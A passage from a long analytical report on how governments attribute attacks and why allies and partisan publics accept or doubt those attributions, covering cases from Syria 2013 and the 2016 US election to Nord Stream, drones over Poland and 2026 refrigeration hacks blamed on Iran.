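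The best evidence that Iraq changed the response comes from before the vote. Cameron told the Commons that he had explained to President Barack Obama the previous weekend that Britain would have to proceed in stages because Iraq had damaged public confidence. Even if Cameron had won the vote, he would have needed the inspectors' report and another vote before joining any strikes.

The effect seems to have faded. In April 2018 Theresa May, then prime minister, joined the strikes that followed the Douma attack without asking the Commons first, and won a vote there afterwards. The share of speeches mentioning Iraq had nearly halved since 2013. Strong counts 56 Conservatives and Northern Irish unionists who had opposed Cameron or abstained but supported May, and 13 MPs who went the other way. He thinks she would probably have won a vote beforehand too, though she succeeded mainly because she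 had acted first. The vote was also on a motion from the Labour leader, Jeremy Corbyn, which made it easier for Conservatives to rally behind her.

### What the vote changed in Washington

The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons* records the American government's own judgment, made with "high confidence", that the Syrian government was responsible. Two days after the British vote, Obama announced that he would ask Congress for approval before striking. Neither chamber had voted on approval when Russia and the United States agreed on the plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons.

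Strong writes that Obama postponed action after losing his main ally. Obama later named Cameron's defeat as a major factor, but he also mentioned the UN inspectors who were still in Syria and the limits of what missiles could achieve. He did not doubt that Assad was guilty, but British distrust could still weaken the American response, much as the cautious ally's withdrawal made the other two drop out in the earlier example.

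### The warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

In the winter of 2021–22, the American and British governments again asked others to believe their claims, this time about Russia. In early December, American officials said Russia was planning an offensive against Ukraine with as many as 175,000 troops. In January, they accused Moscow of preparing to stage an attack on its own proxy forces as a pretext for invasion, and Britain accused it of planning to install a friendly leader in Kyiv. On 3 February, the State Department said Russia planned to fake a video of a Ukrainian attack, using corpses and actors playing mourners.

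Its spokesman, Ned Price, offered no supporting evidence that day. Matt Lee, a reporter for the Associated Press, told Price that he remembered the claims about Iraq's weapons and the assurances that Kabul would not fall. On 17 February, a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, acknowledged at the Security Council that some people were recalling past intelligence failures. He said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one.

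Some of the doubters were allies with good intelligence services. France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, admitted in March that French analysts could see the Russian troops but thought conquering Ukraine would require so much of Russia that Moscow would choose another option. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained in January that the warnings were causing panic. The French disagreed about Russia's intentions and Zelensky was worried about his country's economy, so Iraq was not the main reason for these doubts.

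The invasion proved the main forecast right, but the evidence on the pretext is mixed. The elaborate video never appeared, either because the disclosure stopped it or because the plan was never as firm as officials suggested, but cruder fabrications did. On 18 February, separatist leaders announced an emergency evacuation in videos they had recorded two days earlier, as Bellingcat showed from the files' metadata.

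Burkhard's admission shows that the forecast improved the Americans' standing with at least one ally that had doubted them. It is harder to show that the forecast made later accusations more persuasive. Western governments quickly agreed on who had started the war, but they did not need intelligence to attribute an invasion by a uniformed army. Washington also took new risks with its reputation. In April 2022 American officials told NBC News that they had released some intelligence without being sure of it, including a warning that Russia might use chemical weapons.

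### Iran and the return of the comparison

The conflicts with Iran revived the memory of Iraq, but this time the president rejected the intelligence agencies' assessment. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon. In June, after Israel had begun bombing Iran, President Donald Trump said she was wrong. Reporters asked him how this differed from Iraq in 2003, and he replied that he had never believed Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites soon afterwards.

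President Bush asked the public in 2003 to trust the intelligence agencies' conclusions about Iraq, while President Trump asked it in 2025 to disregard their conclusions about Iran. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer kept Britain out of the first strikes and spoke of having learned from the mistakes of Iraq.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to regain

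The intelligence service in the earlier example accuses 80 per cent of guilty suspects. It accuses 10 per cent of innocent ones if it is careful and 40 per cent if it is careless. Suppose an ally thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the service is careful. An accusation then has a likelihood ratio of 5 and raises the ally's probability that a suspect is guilty from 0.7 to 0.92. Now suppose the service publicly accuses a party that turns out to be innocent. The ally now thinks the service is equally likely to be careful or careless, so the ratio falls to 3.2 and the same accusation raises the probability only to 0.88. An ally with a threshold of 0.9 would have acted on the accusation before the error but not after it.

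A correct accusation does not repair this damage, because a careful service and a careless one are equally likely to accuse a guilty suspect. The ally learns more when the service declines to accuse a suspect who proves innocent, but it would take four such cases to restore the original trust, and people rarely notice them. The example understates how much trust the Americans should have regained over Ukraine, where they correctly forecast an invasion that other experts thought unlikely. A service that was guessing would seldom manage that. But after Iraq the main worry was false alarms, and one accurate alarm is weak evidence of how often the agencies raise false ones.

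An attacker can exploit this distrust without planting any evidence. At the Security Council in January 2022, the Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, recalled the vial that Powell had held up there in 2003 while making the case against Iraq. Analysts could show that the clues in Olympic Destroyer were forged, but they could not refute Nebenzya's point in the same way, because Powell's claims about Iraq's weapons had been wrong.

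## How party loyalty shapes whom people blame

Someone who distrusts the intelligence agencies because of Iraq has reason to doubt all their accusations, but party loyalty can lead a person to accept the agencies' word when it embarrasses the other party and reject it when it embarrasses their own. This is partisan motivated reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether its conclusion suits their party. It can affect who they think carried out an attack and which politicians they blame for failing to prevent it. Researchers have mostly studied how people blame politicians, often after disasters.

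### Blame for Katrina and 9/11

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than 1,000 people. The president was a Republican, while the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans were Democrats, so voters of either party could find an opponent to blame. In May 2006 the political scientists Malhotra and Kuo asked Americans which officials deserved the blame, and varied whether respondents saw the officials' parties and job titles. The online survey had a nationally representative sample of 397 adults, according to START, a research consortium that studies terrorism.

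Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party, while job titles led them to more principled judgments, based on what each official was supposed to do. *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System* (Malhotra, 2008) adds that Republicans and Democrats who saw the job titles changed their views in the same direction. The survey divided 397 people among several versions of the questions, so it is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are.

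One weakness of such designs is that a Republican official and a Democratic one differ in more than their party. *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution* (Healy, Kuo and Malhotra, 2014) addressed this in a national survey about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The survey used appointees whom presidents of both parties had nominated, so it could truthfully link the same person to either party. Partisan bias appeared most often when the official's job was relevant to the attacks. This seems to conflict with the Katrina result, where learning about officials' jobs made people fairer. Perhaps knowing officials' jobs helps people rule out those who had little to do with a failure, but doesn't make them judge the rest more fairly.

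### Agreeing on the facts but not on the culprit

Giving partisans the same facts does not necessarily lead them to agree on whom to blame. Martin Bisgaard's *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (American Journal of Political Science, 2019) reports four randomised experiments in the United States and Denmark in which people saw either good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties changed their view of the economy in the same way, but they credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure.

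Bisgaard also gave people credible arguments for and against holding the government responsible. These did little to reduce the gap, because people changed how persuasive they found the same arguments. An experiment with an invented state budget crisis had a similar result. People ignored neutral expert information when it challenged their party's account, and when it didn't, they used it to blame the other party more.

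*It's their fault* (2021) argues that people show a substantial bias toward blaming the other party when they explain major outcomes in society. Agreement on a fact, such as the origin of an internet address, may therefore do less to bring about a joint response than investigators hope.

### How people can disagree without bias

A gap between the parties does not prove that anyone is reasoning badly. Suppose a president's supporter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the president is mishandling a crisis, and an opponent thinks the chance is 40 per cent. They then hear bad news that is twice as likely if the president is mishandling the crisis as if he is not. By Bayes' rule, the supporter's estimate rises to 18 per cent and the opponent's to 57 per cent. Both have treated the news in the same way, yet the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 39.

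Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Democrats and Republicans in the United States changed their perceptions of the disease in the same direction, usually by similar amounts. Both also blamed President Donald Trump more as the weeks passed. On a scale from 0 to 1, Democrats' blame rose by 0.044 a week and Republicans' by 0.016, so the gap widened. *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* finds that people's existing beliefs about the president's competence explain the gap better than motivated reasoning does.

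The same account can explain much of what Bisgaard found. A voter who sincerely believes that her party manages the economy well has reason to credit it for growth and to look elsewhere for the cause of a recession. She may even have reason to find an argument about responsibility more convincing after good news than after bad. But if she came to believe in the party's competence by ignoring its earlier failures, she is reasoning correctly from a biased starting point.

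Surveys may also exaggerate the division, because some people give the answer that supports their party. Paying people for correct answers about economic statistics reduces the gap between the parties, a researcher told PsyPost in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, but he added that nobody really understands why. Some people may lie when they aren't paid, while others may think harder when they are. This method can't be used for most disputes over attribution, because the survey company would need to know who was guilty.

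These explanations call for different remedies. Evidence can eventually persuade someone who starts from a different prior but weighs it fairly, though it may take a lot. It will do much less to persuade someone who judges its quality by whom it implicates.

### Attacks at home

Two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. The police identified them within days, leaving little doubt about who had done it, but people could still argue about which officials had failed to stop them. Marvel (2014), in *In the wake of public crises, political “blame games” can lead to bad public policies*, found that people's views depended on both who was blaming and who was being blamed. He argues that such disputes also influence which policies people support afterwards.

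The attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 was broadcast live, and many of the attackers filmed themselves. The dispute has been about whether Trump, who had addressed the crowd that morning, was responsible for the violence. The Washington Post and the University of Maryland polled people on this question in December 2021 and again two years later.

| Trump bears a great deal or a good amount of responsibility | December 2021 | December 2023 |
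|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Republicans | 27% | 14% |

Both parties blamed Trump less in the second poll, but the gap between them grew from 65 points to 72. Little new evidence in his favour had emerged between the two polls, while a House committee had published a long case against him. However, Trump was about to become the Republican candidate again, and Republicans who blamed him may have stopped calling themselves Republicans. The second poll also found that a quarter of Americans, and about a third of Republicans, thought it probably or definitely true that FBI operatives had organised and encouraged the attack. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had 26 informants in Washington that day but had authorised none of them to enter the Capitol or encourage crimes.

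The split soon affected the response. In May 2021 a Senate majority of 54 to 35 supported an independent commission, but the bill needed 60 votes and failed. Prosecutors still charged more than 1,500 people. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump granted clemency to nearly all of them.

The murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in Utah on 10 September 2025 shows how quickly people can extend blame from a gunman to a political movement. That evening, before the police had named a suspect, Trump said "radical left" rhetoric was directly responsible. Others soon speculated that the gunman came from the right. On 16 September, prosecutors charged Tyler Robinson with the murder. They quoted messages in which he allegedly wrote that he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred", and they charged no accomplice.

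If the messages are genuine, they support the claim that Robinson opposed Kirk's politics, but not the claim that an organisation directed him. Within two weeks of the charges, Trump had signed an order designating antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, a domestic terrorist organisation, and had instructed agencies by memorandum to investigate networks behind political violence. Lin asks whether responsibility stops with the Chinese hacker George or extends to his associates. The same question arises here, and party loyalty lets people answer it quickly.

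### What the agencies concluded about the 2016 election

In June 2016 the Democratic National Committee revealed that hackers had broken into its network, and the security firm it had hired, CrowdStrike, blamed two Russian groups. Stolen emails that embarrassed the party and its presidential candidate, Hillary Clinton, appeared online over the following months. On 7 October the US government publicly blamed the Russian government, which denied it.

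The CIA, the FBI and the NSA published a fuller assessment on 6 January 2017, two weeks before Trump took office. They had high confidence that President Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign to weaken faith in American democracy and damage Clinton, and that Russia had developed a clear preference for Trump. They also judged that Putin had tried to help Trump's chances when he could, the CIA and the FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. The agencies did not assess whether the campaign had changed the election result.

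This leaves three questions that people often treat as one.

| Question | Agencies' answer in January 2017 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Did Russia interfere? | Yes, with high confidence | The agencies kept most of their evidence secret |
| Did Putin try to help Trump win? | Yes, with high confidence (CIA, FBI) or moderate confidence (NSA) | Outsiders had to infer his intentions, and the agencies relied heavily on one source |
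| Did the interference change the result? | They did not say | Nobody can rerun the election without it |

The evidence on the first question has grown much stronger since 2017. In 2018 the special counsel, Robert Mueller, charged 13 Russians over a social media operation and 12 GRU officers over the hacking. The indictment of the officers identified which of them had sent particular emails and searched for particular phrases. Some sceptics pointed out that the FBI had never taken the Democrats' servers and had worked from CrowdStrike's copies. This matters less because the indictment also covered the officers' accounts and payments.

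On the second question, hurting Clinton in a two-candidate race would help Trump even if Putin expected her to win and wanted to weaken her presidency. At a press conference with Trump in Helsinki in July 2018, Putin said he had wanted Trump to win but still denied interfering. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Witnesses subpoenaed to testify before D.C. grand jury in John Brennan investigation* (2026), Mueller concluded that Russia had meddled on Trump's behalf and that the campaign had welcomed the help. He did not find enough evidence to prove a criminal conspiracy. That finding was about Trump's campaign, not Russia, but supporters of both parties often treated it as settling the other questions too.

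There is no reliable answer to whether Russian interference decided the 2016 US presidential election. Trump won by about 78,000 votes across three states, so even a small effect could have changed the outcome. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) compared survey answers with the Twitter feeds of nearly 1,500 Americans and found no meaningful link between exposure to Russian accounts and changes in attitudes or voting. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of those heavily exposed were already strong Republicans. The result makes it unlikely that Russian tweets decided the election, but it provides little evidence about the effect of the stolen emails, which reached far more people through ordinary news coverage.

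### Ten years of argument

Trump's team responded to the first reports about the CIA's view in December 2016 by recalling Iraq: "These are the same people that said Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction." Iraq gave both parties a reason to doubt the agencies, so it can't explain why the parties divided over Russia. Democrats had been at least as critical of the Iraq intelligence as Republicans, yet most of them believed the agencies about Russia.

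Republican voters also became friendlier to Putin. Gallup found that the share who viewed him favourably rose from 12 per cent in 2015 to 32 per cent in February 2017, while Democrats' opinion of him worsened. In August 2018 Gallup found that three quarters of Americans thought Russia had interfered, and that they were almost evenly divided over whether it had changed the result. Nearly four in five Democrats thought it had, but very few Republicans did. The parties were much closer on whether Russia had interfered, for which there was good evidence, than on whether it had changed the result, for which there was almost none. People could accept that Russia was guilty and still protect their party in how they answered the question about the effect.

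Politicians who studied the evidence were less divided than voters. In March 2018 the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee accepted that Russia had interfered but criticised the agencies' work on Putin's preference for Trump. The Senate Intelligence Committee, also led by Republicans, reviewed the agencies' assessment in more depth. In April 2020, in the fourth of its five bipartisan volumes, it found the assessment sound and reported that the analysts had faced no political pressure. It also judged the NSA's lower confidence a reasonable difference of opinion.

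### Why the beneficiary matters

In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) used survey experiments to study how Americans react when a foreign power takes sides in an election. Their cases included endorsements, threats and operations to influence voters. Even modest interference divided people by party. Americans were more likely to condemn it, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign power backed the opposing party than when it backed their own. But they rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

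The threshold formula offers one explanation. A voter might put the probability of Russia's guilt at 0.7 and the harm of wrongly imposing sanctions at 3. She may value punishing a guilty Russia at 3 if her party was the victim but at only 1 if her party benefited, so her threshold would be 0.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. She would then support sanctions in the first case and oppose them in the second without changing her mind about the evidence. A mistaken military strike might do a harm of 27, and her threshold for a strike would then be at least 0.9 whichever party had benefited.

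If this voter were more certain of Russia's guilt, they would support sanctions under either threshold, but certainty doesn't always overcome loyalty. In another experiment, 73 per cent of Democrats and 76 per cent of Republicans still preferred their own party's candidate after learning that a candidate had definitely asked a foreign power for help. They were choosing a candidate, not a punishment for the foreign power, so many may have disapproved of the request but disliked the other candidate more.

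In a summary for general readers, Tomz and Weeks predict that future interference will leave the public disillusioned and divided over what to do. For an attacker, interference has this advantage over ordinary force because helping one party gives its voters a reason to oppose retaliation. It can work without forged clues, even if everyone knows who did it.

### The dispute reopens

After Trump returned to office, his officials reopened the questions the Senate committee had examined. On 2 July 2025 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, released a review of how the agencies had produced the 2017 assessment. It found that they had rushed, that agency heads had been unusually involved and that too few analysts had seen the most important intelligence. It criticised the agencies for attaching a summary of the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia that Clinton's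 campaign had helped to fund. The reviewers thought the CIA and the FBI had claimed too much confidence in the judgment that Putin had tried to help Trump, but they considered the overall assessment defensible.

Later that month Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, went much further and accused Barack Obama's officials of a "treasonous conspiracy". She released documents from 2016 in which analysts doubted that Russia could change the result by hacking election systems, and argued that the January assessment had contradicted them. Her comparison confuses altering votes with influencing voters. The agencies had concluded that Russia tried to influence voters, which it could do without hacking voting machines, and never said that it had altered votes. Obama's office replied that nothing she released undercut the agencies' conclusion.

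Gabbard's better evidence came from a report that Republican staff on the House Intelligence Committee completed in 2020. The staff argued that the judgment about helping Trump depended on an unclear fragment of one source's report, and that the agencies had left out evidence against it. They also asked why Putin would have held back damaging material about Clinton if he had wanted her to lose. These are serious criticisms of the second answer in the table, but not of the first. Defenders of the assessment can also point out that the Senate committee had seen the secret intelligence too and found the judgment reasonable.

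Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, then asked the Justice Department in October 2025 to prosecute John Brennan, who had run the CIA under Obama, alleging that Brennan had lied to the committee in 2023 about the preparation of the assessment. Newsmax's *Sources* (2026) reports that the referral concerned what he had said about the Steele dossier. Brennan had testified that the CIA opposed including it, but the 2025 review quoted him writing that he thought the information should go in. Both might be true if he had overruled his staff, and prosecutors would have to show that he had knowingly misled the committee. Brennan denies wrongdoing and calls the investigation politically motivated.

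In March 2026 the House Intelligence Committee voted to send the Justice Department classified transcripts, according to Mint's *Former CIA Director John Brennan faces DOJ scrutiny*. In April a career prosecutor who was helping to lead the inquiry left it after expressing doubts about the case, the Los Angeles Times reported. The department brought in Joseph diGenova, a former US attorney who had supported Trump's legal efforts to overturn his 2020 defeat.

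By September prosecutors were also examining whether law enforcement and intelligence officials had conspired against Trump. They summoned Brennan to appear before a grand jury in Florida (ABC News, *Ex-CIA Director John Brennan issued subpoena in Trump "grand conspiracy" investigation*, 2026). Deese's *John Brennan likely to face prosecution in two cases* (2026) reports that his lawyers expected charges in two investigations. His appearance was due on 15 October but was postponed after diGenova resigned. On 13 November NDTV carried a report that the wider investigation had stalled after several senior prosecutors resigned. Nobody had been charged in it.

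A jury would only have to decide whether Brennan had told the truth about how the agencies wrote their report. A conviction would show that he had misled Congress, and might support the complaint that he had pushed for the dossier, but it would not show that Russia was innocent. The lack of charges also does not mean that the agencies were right about Putin's intentions.

### What the split changed

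Party politics slowed the first response. Nearly four months passed between the Democrats' announcement of the hack and the government's accusation. Obama's officials spent part of that time gathering evidence, but they also feared that voters would see an accusation as an attempt to help Clinton. They wanted the leaders of both parties in Congress to speak out together. According to the Washington Post, Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, doubted the intelligence and warned that he would treat a public challenge to Russia as partisan. The leaders eventually sent the states a joint letter about election security that did not mention Russia. The Senate committee later listed the "heavily politicized environment" among the reasons for the administration's caution.

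Obama waited until after the election to retaliate. On 29 December 2016 he expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on the GRU and the FSB.

Congress was more united in the summer of 2017 than its voters were. The House voted 419 to 3, and the Senate 98 to 2, for a law that strengthened sanctions on Russia and let Congress block the president from lifting them. Trump called the law "seriously flawed" but signed it. Members could support it without agreeing on whether Putin had wanted Trump to win. The law also punished Russia for its actions in Ukraine and Syria, and imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea.

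Congress had a more mixed record on election security. In 2018 it gave the states $380 million to protect their voting systems and created a cybersecurity agency, CISA, which helped them do so. Bills that would have set national standards or required campaigns to report foreign offers of help did not become law. McConnell opposed some of them because he thought elections should remain under state control, an old Republican position that doesn't depend on any view of Russia, so it is hard to tell how many of these bills would have passed without the dispute.

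The government began to undo some of this work in 2025. It disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February, cut CISA's support for election officials and announced in August that it would dismantle most of the intelligence centre that tracked foreign influence. Officials said these bodies had wasted money or helped to censor Americans, so the argument over 2016 was not the only reason. But the cuts leave fewer people to detect the next operation, whichever party it is meant to help. Those who remain have also seen prosecutors spend a year investigating how their predecessors reached a judgment. If an analyst writes "moderate confidence" next time, the reason may be weaker evidence or concern about a future grand jury investigation.

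## Attacks that leave allies unsure whether to respond

The argument over the 2016 election divided the United States, but its president could still expel Russian officials without asking other countries. NATO's 32 members must all agree before the alliance acts. They may disagree about who carried out an attack and about whether it was serious enough to need a response.

### What Articles 4 and 5 require

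Article 4 of NATO's 1949 treaty lets any member that believes its territory, independence or security is threatened call the others together to consult, but doesn't oblige them to do anything more. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each must then help by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which may include force but doesn't have to.

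Every NATO member has a seat on the North Atlantic Council, which does not vote. Officials often circulate a draft with a deadline, and the draft becomes policy unless someone objects in time.

The allies' first invocation of Article 5 depended on attribution. On 12 September 2001, they agreed that the article would apply to the previous day's attacks if it turned out that these had been directed from abroad. They confirmed that this condition was met on 2 October, after American officials had briefed them on the evidence against al-Qaeda. Confirmation took three weeks even though nearly 3,000 people had died and no ally doubted that the attacks were serious.

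NATO has since widened the range of attacks that might lead it to invoke Article 5. It declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could, in 2016 that hybrid warfare could, and in 2021 that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. The Council would decide each case as it arose. NATO has not set a minimum number of deaths or cost of damage, since attackers could use a fixed limit to judge how much they could safely do. But without one, members can honestly disagree about whether an attack is serious enough to invoke Article 5.

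Albania considered invoking NATO's Article 5 after hackers disabled government computer systems in July 2022. In September it blamed Iran and broke off diplomatic relations. The United States agreed with the attribution and imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry two days later. Despite that agreement, Prime Minister Edi Rama decided against invoking Article 5.

### How a small attack makes doubt matter more

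A gray-zone operation is a hostile act that the attacker keeps below the level that would clearly justify a military or alliance response. Concealing the attacker's identity helps more when the act is smaller, because allies need to be surer of it before they respond. In the earlier formula, an ally that gains 1 by punishing the attacker and loses 3 by punishing an innocent party has to be 75 per cent sure who is responsible. If the attack does less damage, the ally might gain only 0.5 by punishing the attacker, and would have to be 86 per cent sure. An ally that is 80 per cent sure would respond to the larger attack but not to the smaller one.

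The ally can avoid this by choosing a milder response. Governments usually do, so attackers can expect little punishment for small attacks even when everyone knows who carried them out.

Russia used both kinds of doubt in Crimea. On 27 February 2014, armed men in unmarked green uniforms seized the Crimean parliament, and soon surrounded Ukrainian bases with very little shooting. On 4 March, President Vladimir Putin claimed that the men were local self-defence forces and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March. Putin admitted on 17 April that Russian troops had taken part.

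Russia kept up its denial for about six weeks, but few governments believed it. American and European leaders blamed Russia within days, and on 17 March they imposed travel bans and asset freezes on a small number of officials. Article 5 did not apply because Ukraine did not belong to NATO. Ukraine's acting defence minister told colleagues that the country could field only about 5,000 combat-ready troops. The missing insignia may have mattered more to Ukrainian soldiers, who had to decide in the first hours whether to fire on people who might be local civilians.

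### Nord Stream and the suspicion that moved

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured three of the four Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany, in international waters near the Danish island of Bornholm. Three days later NATO called the damage sabotage and promised a united response to any attack on allies' infrastructure, but did not name a suspect.

Many Western politicians suspected Russia, which had already stopped sending gas through the pipelines. Four days before the explosions, a Danish patrol boat had photographed a Russian naval vessel near the site, and the vessel could carry a small submarine. But Russia's state gas company was the pipelines' main owner, and it could stop the gas without blowing anything up. Moscow accused the British navy in October. In February 2023 the American journalist Seymour Hersh, relying mainly on one unnamed source, accused the United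 States.

The following month, American and German news organisations reported that investigators suspected a pro-Ukrainian group, which had allegedly sailed from the German port of Rostock in a chartered yacht, the Andromeda. Investigators found traces of explosives on board. Ukraine's government denied involvement, and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, warned that somebody might have staged the operation to frame Ukraine. His warning was sensible, but the intact yacht and the forged identity papers used to charter it gave investigators people to look for, which false clues planted in a computer program usually don't.

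In March 2023, Russia asked the UN Security Council for an international inquiry into the Nord Stream explosions. Only China and Brazil voted with it, and the other twelve members abstained. Sweden closed its own investigation on 7 February 2024 because it had no jurisdiction, and passed its material to Germany. Danish police closed theirs on 26 February, concluding that the explosions were deliberate but that there were insufficient grounds for a criminal case in Denmark. Neither country said who was responsible. People who saw the closures as a cover-up had no way to check, but the stated reasons were legal and are little help in identifying who was responsible.

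Germany obtained a warrant in June 2024 for Volodymyr Zhuravlov, a Ukrainian diver living in Poland. He left for Ukraine before the Polish police could arrest him. Polish prosecutors explained that Germany had not entered his name in the register of wanted people. In August 2025 Italian police arrested another Ukrainian, Serhii Kuznietsov, whom German prosecutors suspected of coordinating the operation. He denied it. Zhuravlov had returned to Poland, and police there arrested him at the end of September.

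Courts in two allied countries then ruled differently on Germany's extradition requests. On 17 October 2025 a Warsaw court refused to extradite Zhuravlov and released him. The judge reasoned that if Ukraine had organised the explosions, they were a lawful act in a defensive war, and that Germany had no jurisdiction over international waters. He did not decide whether Zhuravlov had taken part. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who had already said that the problem with Nord Stream 2 was that it had been built, welcomed the decision. Italy's highest court cancelled a first extradition order on procedural grounds but upheld a second in November, and Kuznietsov was in German custody by the end of that month.

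Germany's Federal Court of Justice kept him there in a decision published in January 2026. The court found it highly likely that he had acted for a foreign state, but held that this did not protect him from prosecution. A conviction would therefore not necessarily show who in that state gave the order.

The allies at first disagreed about who had sabotaged the Nord Stream pipelines, and later about whether the sabotage was a crime. More evidence could help settle only the first disagreement, because the Polish judge refused extradition even while assuming Germany's version of events was true. The early doubt may also have kept NATO from acting on its suspicions in September 2022 and punishing Russia for something that, if the German prosecutors are right, Ukrainians did. The practical difference would have been small, since the allies were already punishing Russia for the invasion. Germany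 continued to arm Ukraine while it prosecuted Ukrainians for the sabotage.

### Drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russia sent more than 400 drones against Ukraine, and about 20 of them entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot down up to four, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4.

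Everyone agreed that the drones were Russian, so the dispute was about intent. Russia's defence ministry said it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. Belarus, from which some of the drones had come, said jamming had sent them off course. On 11 September President Donald Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake". Tusk replied the next day that it was not, "and we know it". Pistorius also thought the incursion was deliberate. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called it reckless whether or not it was intentional. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said that Russia had certainly launched the drones on purpose, but that it was still unclear whether it had aimed them at Poland.

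The number of drones makes an accident less likely, since a few might stray, but about 20 had never done so in one night before. Investigators also reported that some carried extra fuel tanks, which would have helped them reach Poland. However, many were cheap decoys without warheads, and Ukraine does jam Russian drones. The incursion could also have been partly deliberate and partly accidental if Russia planned routes close to the border without caring how many drones crossed it.

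The allies had a recent reason to be careful. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and early reports blamed Russia. By the next day the Polish president and NATO's secretary general thought it was probably a Ukrainian air defence missile that had missed its target. Poland made a similar mistake in 2025, when one of its diplomats showed the UN Security Council a photograph of a damaged house in the village of Wyryki. A Polish newspaper later reported that the damage, the most serious of the night, had probably come from a Polish fighter's missile. Tusk answered that Russia was responsible for all the consequences of its drones, which was a fair point about blame but didn't address how the house was damaged.

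On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that brought more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members. This response made sense whether the drones came by accident or on purpose, because Poland needed better protection from them either way. The disagreement about intent would have mattered more if an ally had proposed striking the launch sites.

### The refrigeration attacks of 2026

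On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration equipment at about 700 French shops and food businesses. Food spoiled, and at least 15 units caught fire. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), a joint report by France's cyber and intelligence agencies, adds that the hackers reached small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects. One supermarket owner put the national cost at up to tens of millions of euros, according to *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

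A second wave came on 2 November. Supermarkets in Belgium, Luxembourg, Sweden, Ireland, the Netherlands, Estonia and Finland found their freezers set to 50°C, as Infobae's *La Unión Europea prepara nuevas sanciones contra Irán por los ciberataques* (2026) describes. Hackers also attacked France's blood service, which moved some of its blood and lost none. Iran and Russia were the obvious suspects, since the United States was at war with Iran and Europe suspected Russia of a sabotage campaign. Some people also wondered about attacks that used AI.

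On 9 November, four weeks after the first attack, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had taken ten years to blame Russian military intelligence for the sabotage of TV5Monde. The French agencies published four grounds:

- The attackers' servers had also scouted industrial equipment made by Schneider Electric, using techniques that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April.
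- The attackers found their targets with FOFA, a search tool that the unit normally uses.
- CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet linked to the unit, publicised the attack on 13 October.
- Investigators found traces of Farsi on the attackers' servers.

None of these clues is very strong alone. Anyone can use FOFA, and the scouting used Modbus, a standard industrial protocol, on its usual port. An outlet could have read about the attack in the French news and publicised it a day later. An attacker can plant Farsi, and Russian hackers had once worked from Iranian servers. Experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy, which means many groups were capable of it. The agencies described the clues as a body of evidence, but they did not give a confidence level or show how independent the clues were.

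The unit's past behaviour strengthens the case. According to the French agencies, it had claimed attacks on Israeli refrigeration equipment in March and April. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026), an NPR report, adds that a video about an Israeli food plant was released in early October under the name Cyber Isnaad Front, supposedly one of the unit's cover names. It included a taunt in French about protests in France. A hacker who wanted to frame the unit could have copied its methods after seeing the video, but would have had only days to prepare. The agencies did not list the video among their grounds.

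Some published accounts make the evidence look stronger than it is. Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* mentions Iranian internet addresses among the clues. The French report describes two such addresses, but in connection with a different Iranian unit's attempt to hijack video screens during the 2024 Olympics.

### Who joined France

Iran denied the charge on 10 November. Its foreign ministry said France was projecting "its own governance failures", according to Khaleej Times' *Iran rejects France's 'baseless, one-sided accusations' on fridge cyberattack* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Unable To Manage Fridges'* notes that the ministry did not answer the technical evidence.

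Other governments supported France without publishing findings of their own.

| | On the October attack in France | On the later attacks |
|---|---|---|
| France | Blamed Shahid Kaveh | Blamed nobody |
| European Union | Took note of the French finding and began preparing sanctions | Blamed nobody |
| Germany | Backed France and warned Tehran | Had not established who hit German shops |
| United States | Made no formal accusation; agencies reportedly suspected Iran with low confidence | Reportedly considered Iran the leading suspect |

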